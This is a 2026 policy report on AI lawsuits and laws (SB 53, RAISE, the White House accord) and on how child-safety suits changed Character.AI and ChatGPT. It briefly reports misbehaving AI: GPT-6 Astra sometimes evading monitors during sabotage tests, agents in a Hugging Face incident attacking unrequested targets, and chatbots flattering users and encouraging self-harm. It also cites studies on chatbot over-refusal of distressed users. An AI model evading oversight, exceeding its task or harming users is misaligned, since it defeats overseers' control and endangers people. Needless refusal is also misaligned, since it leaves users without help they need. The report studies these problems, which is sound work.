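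That September, a dispute tested whether SB 53 would constrain AI companies in practice. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to comply with SB 53. The framework sorts models into three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

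OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and pointed to the evaluations it had published under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just made prominent.

The wording of the newer framework may help OpenAI. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But OpenAI had evidence it could have used to assign a tier. A model belongs in the second loss-of-control tier if it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The Astra system card reports that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to attempt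 sabotage. If OpenAI had published a tier, the public would know whether the company considers that reliable evasion.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors that month. The fine alone would hardly deter it, although a finding that it had broken a safety law could hurt it in other ways.

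New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The version that legislators originally passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The RAISE Act's main duties begin in January 2027, so it cannot yet have forced companies to act.

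Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. People who warned of catastrophe have won laws in three states, but governors in California and New York blocked or removed the strictest provisions.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

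On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, AI company employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means using AI to build more capable AI, which could make progress too fast for people to check. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,200 the next day.

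According to SmarterX, the signatories included people who direct the research, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They asked only for the means to slow down, and did not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a statement in which the company said the world would need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future".

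According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the Hugging Face hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI decided to pause months before California sued it over its cybersecurity incidents.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slowdown. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two developments, neither of them a lawsuit, had changed his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and in the Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause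 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed that companies first let outside assessors work inside them, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, responded favorably. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman also called for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating a slowdown treaty with China.

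In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If companies design their own slowdown, it might protect whichever company is ahead.

The federal government nevertheless chose self-regulation. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that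 this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. A committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, but if a company advertised its commitment to it and then ignored it, a state could cite that as deception, as with any other broken safety pledge. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

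In November Amodei proposed legislation that would bind every leading developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded assessors, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. Amodei's proposal is an early outline of possible legislation and does not yet bind either company.

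## The case that lawsuits push safety work in the wrong direction

Critics of the lawsuits think legal pressure often leads AI companies to make the wrong changes, whereas both of the arguments above assume that pressure makes companies safer. Civil-liberties groups expect a company that fears a suit to check identities, monitor conversations and avoid difficult subjects. Some legal scholars worry that liability will keep useful products off the market or leave the market to companies rich enough to pay. People concerned about catastrophe object that a company can satisfy a court by improving a chatbot's replies while its most capable models remain hard to control.

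### Age checks and adults' privacy

A company must learn something about every user to tell which ones are teenagers and treat them differently. OpenAI mostly does this by estimating age. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, its age-prediction model uses the account's age, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. If the model classifies someone as probably under 18, ChatGPT blocks potentially harmful content. A misclassified adult must supply a live selfie, a government ID or both to lift the restrictions. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) reports that OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult.

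The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, opposed several age-verification bills in an August letter to a Senate committee, citing a data breach at the chat service Discord and the hacking of an age-verification company. In an article on the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors away from chatbots that simulate friendship, EFF adds that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and that others will give up a service rather than identify themselves. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* makes similar objections from a libertarian position.

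These groups are criticizing bills, but a lawsuit could have the same result. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT, according to *Age Verification Florida* (2026), a blog post by the face-recognition vendor CaraComp. If the judge agreed, OpenAI would need some way to tell minors from adults, and no legislature would have weighed the burden on adults. Still, lawsuits are only one source of this pressure. Huxiu attributes the new identity checks to European and British rules, age-verification laws in more than 25 US states and export controls, among other causes.

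Defenders reply that safeguards for teenagers don't help a 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) called for compulsory checks two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Some child advocates distrust the companies' checks for a different reason. Megan Garcia, the mother who brought the *Garcia* suit, called Character.AI's plan "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The privacy risk depends heavily on the method. A company that receives only a yes or no has much less data for a thief to steal than one that stores passport scans, and a court or legislature could require the first method.

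### Refusing people who need to talk

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. He argues that if the developer had to pay whenever a user used the answer to harm themselves, it might rationally make the model "clam up far more often than is desirable". Anthropic seems to have considered this danger. Its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

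A refusal can hurt someone who is discussing suicide with a chatbot, and many people could be affected. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide on it each week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, described feeling insulted when a chatbot misread what they wanted, and one wished it would ask what they meant before refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that refusals about suicide and self-harm were more empathetic than refusals on other subjects, but that about 40% still took a negative stance.

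In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,200 social-media posts about suicide or self-harm. An AI judge recorded whether each model engaged with the post and checked its reply for 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Phi-4-mini refused most often, at 21% to 28% depending on the set of posts, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 10% to 19% and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at 3% to 7%. The other five models hardly ever refused. Engaging with the post did not make a reply safe, however, as the judge found at least one fault in 13% to 64% of replies, depending on the model and the posts.

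The researchers then tried to reduce the refusals. When they told Llama-3.1-8B which suicide-related themes a Reddit post contained, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. They also removed a pattern of internal activity from Phi-4-mini that accompanies refusals of harmful requests in general. In a sample with many refusals, explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, but faulty replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. A response protocol written with clinicians worked far better. When the models had both the protocol and the theme labels, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, and the models that had refused most became more willing to engage.

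These results show that over-refusal exists, not that lawsuits cause it. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, three months before the *Garcia* suit. OpenAI did make ChatGPT more restrictive after the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents sued the company, but within two months of the suit Altman announced plans to relax most of those restrictions, as Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* recounts.

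The families' lawyers allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, and they can also point out that they are not asking chatbots to stay silent. The clinicians' protocol suggests that a company can prevent such encouragement without making the chatbot refuse to talk. A cautious company might still prefer refusals, because no plaintiff can use a transcript of a refusal to prove encouragement. The study covers single posts rather than long conversations, so it doesn't show whether the protocol would work over three months.

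Free-speech critics object to the suits themselves. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* argues that Garcia's claim punishes words, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot told her son. A court would then have to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a restriction on speech, and the claim would probably fail. *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU, adds that a chatbot's output is not a product under product liability law. It relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which an appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. Plaintiffs reply that they are challenging the chatbot's design and lack of warnings, and the *Garcia* judge let the case proceed despite a First Amendment defense.

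### Reading conversations and calling the police

In August 2025, the month of the Raine suit, OpenAI disclosed that it sends some conversations to human reviewers if a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that it may refer the user to the police. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai describes users reacting angrily, many of whom had treated ChatGPT as private.

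Newer lawsuits would push OpenAI to report more to the authorities. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Survivors sued in September, alleging that OpenAI had known about the plan and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province sued later that month. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. According to the complaint, safety staff recommended calling the police, but Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province wants a court to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

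A duty to report threats could catch many harmless people. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 alarming conversations a month, two of them from people who would attack someone. If victims can sue over a missed attacker but hardly anyone can sue over a needless report, the safest policy for the company is to report all 1,000. The police would receive the names of 998 people who were never going to attack anyone.

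The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case have a good answer to the privacy objection. OpenAI had already flagged the conversations, so much of the privacy was gone, and the suits concern what it did with that information. OpenAI (2026) already allows itself to give governments user data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A court could therefore limit the duty to report to cases where reviewers reach that conclusion, which would be far narrower than requiring a report of every alarming conversation. But even a narrow duty gives a company a reason to keep scanning users' conversations.

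### Strict liability and useful products

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that even a careful company would pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose answers about medicine doses earn a developer $4 million a year and are worth a further $20 million to users, but cause $10 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Society gains a net $14 million. Under strict liability the developer loses $6 million, so it drops the feature. Under negligence it pays nothing because it took reasonable care, so it keeps the feature.

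Shavell and Weil agree that this is a problem but prefer to solve it with subsidies. In this example, a $20 million payment for answering questions about doses would make the feature worth keeping. Ramakrishnan replies that the subsidy would have to be this specific. If the government gave the company $50 million for AI development in general, the company would keep the money and still save $6 million by dropping the feature. Legislatures are unlikely to set a separate subsidy for every useful thing a model can do.

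One reply, which an English judge made about dangerous machines in 1880, is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan counters that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market even though they did far more good than harm. John McGinnis, a Northwestern law professor quoted in JURIST, argues that courts see the person an AI system injured but often cannot see the system's benefits. Hyperdimensional notes that innovative technologies have often enjoyed limits on liability, and lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Meta's settlement with the states makes social media a weaker example.

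The Institute for Law & AI draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. It considers liability indispensable because experts disagree so much about AI's risks. This is a reasonable case for liability in general, but it does not settle whether a careful company should pay.

The objection to strict liability applies more to proposals for new law than to the current suits, because families who sue under product liability must still prove a defect. Ramakrishnan himself would make some suits easier. If a model encouraged a user to commit suicide or endorsed obvious delusions, he would let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. He and the families' lawyers seem to disagree less about claims like Garcia's than about the medicine question.

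### Who can afford the lawsuits

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argues that liability could entrench the largest AI companies. It called the occasional wrongful-death suit "a mere nuisance" for OpenAI, then worth $500 billion. It mainly criticizes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people harmed by AI systems bring federal product-liability claims. Under the bill, a small team that publishes an open-source model and can't afford lawyers or insurance might be liable for an app that somebody else built with it. EFF likewise expects the GUARD Act's fines of up to $250,000 per violation to lead small developers to block young users or abandon conversational features.

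The argument also applies to copyright. Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement, but a start-up that had copied 200,000 books would owe $150 million at the usual statutory minimum of $750 each, which would probably bankrupt it. If incumbents pay for past copying and keep the models they built, a large settlement may protect them from new competitors.

One reply is that the start-up doesn't have to copy pirated books, which were the subject of the *Bartz* settlement. It could buy 200,000 used copies at $10 each for $2 million, although it would still have to defend training on them. For injuries, Public Knowledge proposes holding responsible the company that offers the chatbot to the public, rather than the developer of the underlying model. That would protect open-source developers and still let families sue. It would make no difference to OpenAI, which both develops ChatGPT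 and offers it to the public.

### What would carry over to an autonomous agent

Ramakrishnan points out that companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, largely to speed up AI research. Product liability does not cover a model that escapes from an internal test, because nobody has bought it. He also fears that a company facing damages it cannot pay might take more risks, since only a spectacular success could save it, and he thinks liability discourages companies from investigating their own models.

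If lawsuits mainly reward changes that a jury can see, companies may put too little work into control. Even Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families, has complained about superficial fixes. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, she told Bloomberg that the ban gave the company no more reason to design its chatbots differently, although adults are vulnerable to manipulation too. Matthew Bergman, another of the families' lawyers, was more impressed and said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way.

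Some child-safety measures would be more useful for agents than others. Age prediction would help very little, because it estimates the user's age, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment with no teenage user to identify. Identity checks have a wider use, and Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic expects to require them more often as agents take on more complex tasks. They could help investigators find a criminal who told an agent to break into a bank, but they would not stop an agent that broke in on its own initiative.

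Crisis routing, which sends alarming conversations to trained staff, is more promising. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra similarly alerts staff. A company that has built a fast, well-staffed review system for suicidal users can apply some of what it learned to agents. But it would need a new detector, since software that detects despair will not detect a stolen password. The reviewers would also have to stop the agent before it did any damage, perhaps within seconds. And the agent might hide what it was doing, as Astra sometimes managed to do when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

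Parental controls restrict a child's access to the model. A parent who uses them to block ChatGPT after 10 p.m. has not limited which files or bank accounts an agent can open, which is the kind of access that controls on an agent must restrict. The general idea of letting a responsible person set permissions carries over, but almost none of the engineering does. Likewise, the clinicians' protocol improves replies to distressed people but has no bearing on whether an agent obeys a limit.

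Of these measures, only crisis routing would help much with loss of control, and it would need substantial changes first. Defenders of the lawsuits can answer that nobody designed the other measures for that purpose. They can also point out that Iowa and California have already sued over agents and cybersecurity, and that negligence law, unlike product liability, covers a model that escapes from an internal test. Ramakrishnan agrees about negligence but still thinks developers need regulation before harm occurs.

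### Whether one concern crowds out the other

A company busy with child safety might neglect work on controlling its AI, or the reverse. The more familiar accusation is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version of this argument, in which warnings of extinction produce hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper casts doubt on the first step because the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings.

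Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the accusation that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's current harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits, and rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants remained more concerned about these current problems than about catastrophe. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

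This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not stop people from caring about the other. Talking about familiar harms may even help campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long, while concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, including damage to mental health. Some people who would have ignored a warning about extinction might therefore support AI regulation after hearing about a teenager's death.

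However, Hoes and Gilardi tested public opinion, not company budgets. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but an engineer who spends a month on age prediction cannot spend the same month on monitoring agents. A company facing lawsuits might hire a second engineer, or it could move the first one from monitoring agents to age prediction.

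## Whether lawsuits over harm to minors changed chatbots

Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over what chatbots said to teenagers, and both companies have since restricted how teenagers can use their products. Character.AI made its biggest change a year after the first suit. OpenAI promised new safeguards on the day a family first sued it over a teenager's death. Regulators, journalists and legislators were pressing for similar changes at the time, so the dates alone don't show how much the lawsuits contributed.

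### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots based on real or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had sexualized conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Her lawyers call it the first U.S. wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

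Garcia also sued Character.AI's two founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google and left in 2021 after it refused to release one they had developed (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Google rehired both in August 2024, in a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of Character.AI's technology. The families' lawyers argue that this history makes Google partly responsible.

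Character.AI made some changes almost immediately. In the week of the filing, it said it would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, notify people who had been chatting for an hour and adjust its models for minors. In December 2024 two Texas families sued the company. One alleged that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Within days Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers.

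The company also asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case. In May 2025 the judge let much of it proceed, including the product liability claims. Character.AI had argued that its chatbot was a service, but the judge treated it as a product because Garcia was challenging specific design features. According to National Law Review, the judge let Character.AI invoke its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The company could still raise that question later. In July the judge refused to let it appeal immediately, so it faced a possible trial over its design choices.

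On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and then reduce the limit further. Teenagers would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters, and the company would introduce a new system for checking ages.

In January 2026, court filings disclosed that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The terms are confidential, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The settlement meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbot was defective, and no appeals court would review the May ruling. Other judges can follow the ruling's reasoning but aren't bound by it.

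### Why Character.AI shut minors out

Character.AI banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots after it was sued, but it gave a different reason for the ban. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in its chats. The month before the ban, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affected children. Character.AI's explanation is probably incomplete, since a defendant has little reason to say that a lawsuit changed its behavior.

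The other companies' behavior suggests the FTC was only part of the cause. OpenAI and Meta received the same kind of order but kept their chatbots open to teenagers. Character.AI, which said it was going further than its peers, also faced more lawsuits over minors than they did. By mid-November, two law firms alone had six cases pending against it in federal courts. However, its main product was companionship, which made it a more obvious target for both regulators and families.

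A new California law, SB 243, may also have influenced the company. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, about two weeks before the announcement, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal statements, including a referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

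- disclose that the user is talking to an AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

SB 243 relies partly on lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 100,000 injured teenagers each proved one violation, the operator would owe at least $100 million.

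Character.AI could have complied with SB 243 and still let teenagers chat. Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. The GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide, may have mattered more. Two US senators introduced it the day before Character.AI's announcement, and the company could expect some credit for acting before Congress forced it to.

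Journalists had also embarrassed the company. In 2024 the BBC found chatbots on its site that impersonated two dead British teenagers. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child.

The lawsuits still seem to be the main reason Character.AI went further than its rivals, while the regulators and the Senate bill help explain why it acted in October. These causes are hard to separate because Garcia campaigned for SB 243, and without her suit, legislators would have had a less prominent case to cite.

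The ban only partly matches what the plaintiffs wanted. Meetali Jain called it a "good first step" but objected that it left the chatbots' design unchanged. She also worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the characters.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Their lawyers drew heavily on the claims and findings in the Character.AI litigation.

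According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This could be powerful evidence of a design defect, because the Raines can point to a safeguard OpenAI already had instead of having to prove that engineers could build one. OpenAI could answer that a request for song lyrics is easier to recognize than a teenager's state of mind, and that abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person can itself be dangerous.

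The Raines later added an allegation that, in the year before Adam died, OpenAI twice loosened the rules on self-harm in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. They say the changes meant ChatGPT was supposed to continue conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them. If a jury agreed, the case would involve a deliberate decision as well as an inadequate safeguard.

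OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI also said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The repeated referrals are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but they also show that ChatGPT could detect the danger many times and continue the conversation.

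### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. They then asked the state courts to coordinate these with *Raine*, so that one judge could manage the shared evidence and legal disputes. Their motion attacks five features of ChatGPT:

- a persistent memory that stores intimate details about the user;
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy;
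- flattery that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions;
- replies that encourage the user to keep the conversation going;
- constant availability, which can replace human relationships.

All eight cases involve GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model, and deaths or injuries from April 2025 onward. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product.

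Only two of the eight cases, those of Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, concern minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the motion and warns that it is a partisan document, but the ages are not in dispute. Most of the other plaintiffs, or the relatives they lost, were in their twenties, thirties or forties, so parental controls would not have protected them. Preventing all eight injuries would have required changing how the model treated adults too.

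The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), issued on February 3, coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431 and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Coordination saves work for both sides, but it can delay a family whose case was ahead of the others.

The number of cases then grew quickly. In July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on December 1. Microsoft is also a defendant.

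Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Swift reports that the litigation could last for years. Any effect the cases have had on ChatGPT so far has therefore come from the threat of a judgment, the cost of litigation and the publicity.

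OpenAI is also making the argument that failed in *Garcia*, calling ChatGPT a "software-based service". If that argument succeeds, the families could still argue negligence. Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, says the companies made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

Another difficulty is that nobody writes a chatbot's replies line by line. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei's observation that developers often do not know why a model chooses certain words. If developers can't trace a harmful reply to a particular decision, it is harder to say which safer design they should have used. This objection is weaker for ChatGPT's memory, which engineers deliberately built and could have switched off for minors. But flattery emerges from training, so the families may need internal documents to show that OpenAI knew about it and had a workable fix.

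### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI's explanations mostly concern users' needs, even when it made a change soon after a lawsuit.

| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rolled back a GPT-4o update | The update had made the model too flattering | Users were complaining; the Raines had not yet sued |
| August 4, 2025 | Added break reminders in long sessions | It wanted people to use ChatGPT in a healthy way | Three weeks before *Raine* |
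| August 26, 2025 | Promised better safeguards for users in distress | "Our top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" | The Raines sued that day |
| September 29, 2025 | Launched parental controls | Families may need help setting limits suited to a teenager's development | The FTC had begun its inquiry, and the Senate had held a hearing |
| December 18, 2025 | Added rules for under-18s to the Model Spec | Teenagers have different developmental needs from adults | Seven more suits in November; SB 243 was about to take effect |
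| January 20, 2026 | Began wider use of age prediction | It could protect teenagers while giving adults more freedom | SB 243 was in force |
| February 13, 2026 | Withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day | Ten days after the coordination order |
| By November 2026 | Released ChatGPT for Teens | It said more generally that it would keep working with experts to "build additional safeguards" | Florida had sued in June, and eight more states in October |

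The April rollback and the break reminders came before *Raine*, so that suit did not cause them. The rollback is especially informative because it addressed flattery, which later became one of the plaintiffs' main complaints. OpenAI reversed the update within days, mostly because users disliked it.

The August 26 statement is much more closely connected to the suit. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had persuaded it to publish sooner. The New York Times reported on Adam's death the same day, so the suit and the coverage probably had a combined effect. They clearly affected when OpenAI announced its plans, though it may have made some of those plans earlier.

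The Raines had asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. OpenAI launched parental controls within five weeks of the suit and later introduced age prediction, but it did not adopt a general rule of ending such conversations. OpenAI said it was already working on the safeguards, and Character.AI had offered parents some information about their children's activity since March. The suit probably made OpenAI move faster, but the company might have added some form of parental controls anyway.

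By December there were too many other pressures to attribute most of the changes to *Raine*. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had testified to the Senate in September, the FTC was waiting for answers, and SB 243 would apply from January. Anthropic announced work on detecting underage users in the same month that OpenAI published its under-18 rules. The lawsuits added to the pressure, but so did the leaked Meta documents and years of campaigning over social media.

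The evidence that lawsuits led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o is weaker than the timing suggests. OpenAI announced the decision on January 29, 2026, the day before a hearing on whether to coordinate the cases about that model, but it withdrew several other old models at the same time. It had also removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it for paying customers after users protested. The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason not to keep the model indefinitely. OpenAI's explanation that few people used it (0.1% of users) is also plausible, although that could be as many as 800,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users.

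### Florida and Oregon

Florida's June 2026 suit and Oregon's in November came too late to explain most of these changes. They matter more because they challenge whether the changes work. Florida raised concerns similar to those in the eight-state suits of October, and its attorney general wants a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts, including Florida's, would consider many of the same claims at the same time. OpenAI could win in one state and still have to change its product because of a ruling in another.

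Oregon sued OpenAI in a county court in Portland, seeking $2.035 billion. Attorney General Dan Rayfield says OpenAI has "failed to meaningfully fix their dangerous platform", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). The suit rests on the state's consumer-protection law, and Rayfield told OPB that no single incident in Oregon led to it.

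Two of Oregon's allegations concern safeguards that OpenAI already advertises. OpenAI requires users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's consent, but Oregon alleges that the company often fails to check for it. If that is true, it weakens part of OpenAI's defense in *Raine*, because the company can hardly rely much on a teenager's breach of a consent rule it doesn't enforce.

The other allegation concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which links a teenager's account to a parent's. Oregon says teenagers can easily bypass its protections, and that it did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health. OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB's request for comment, but has previously called community safety a "top priority".

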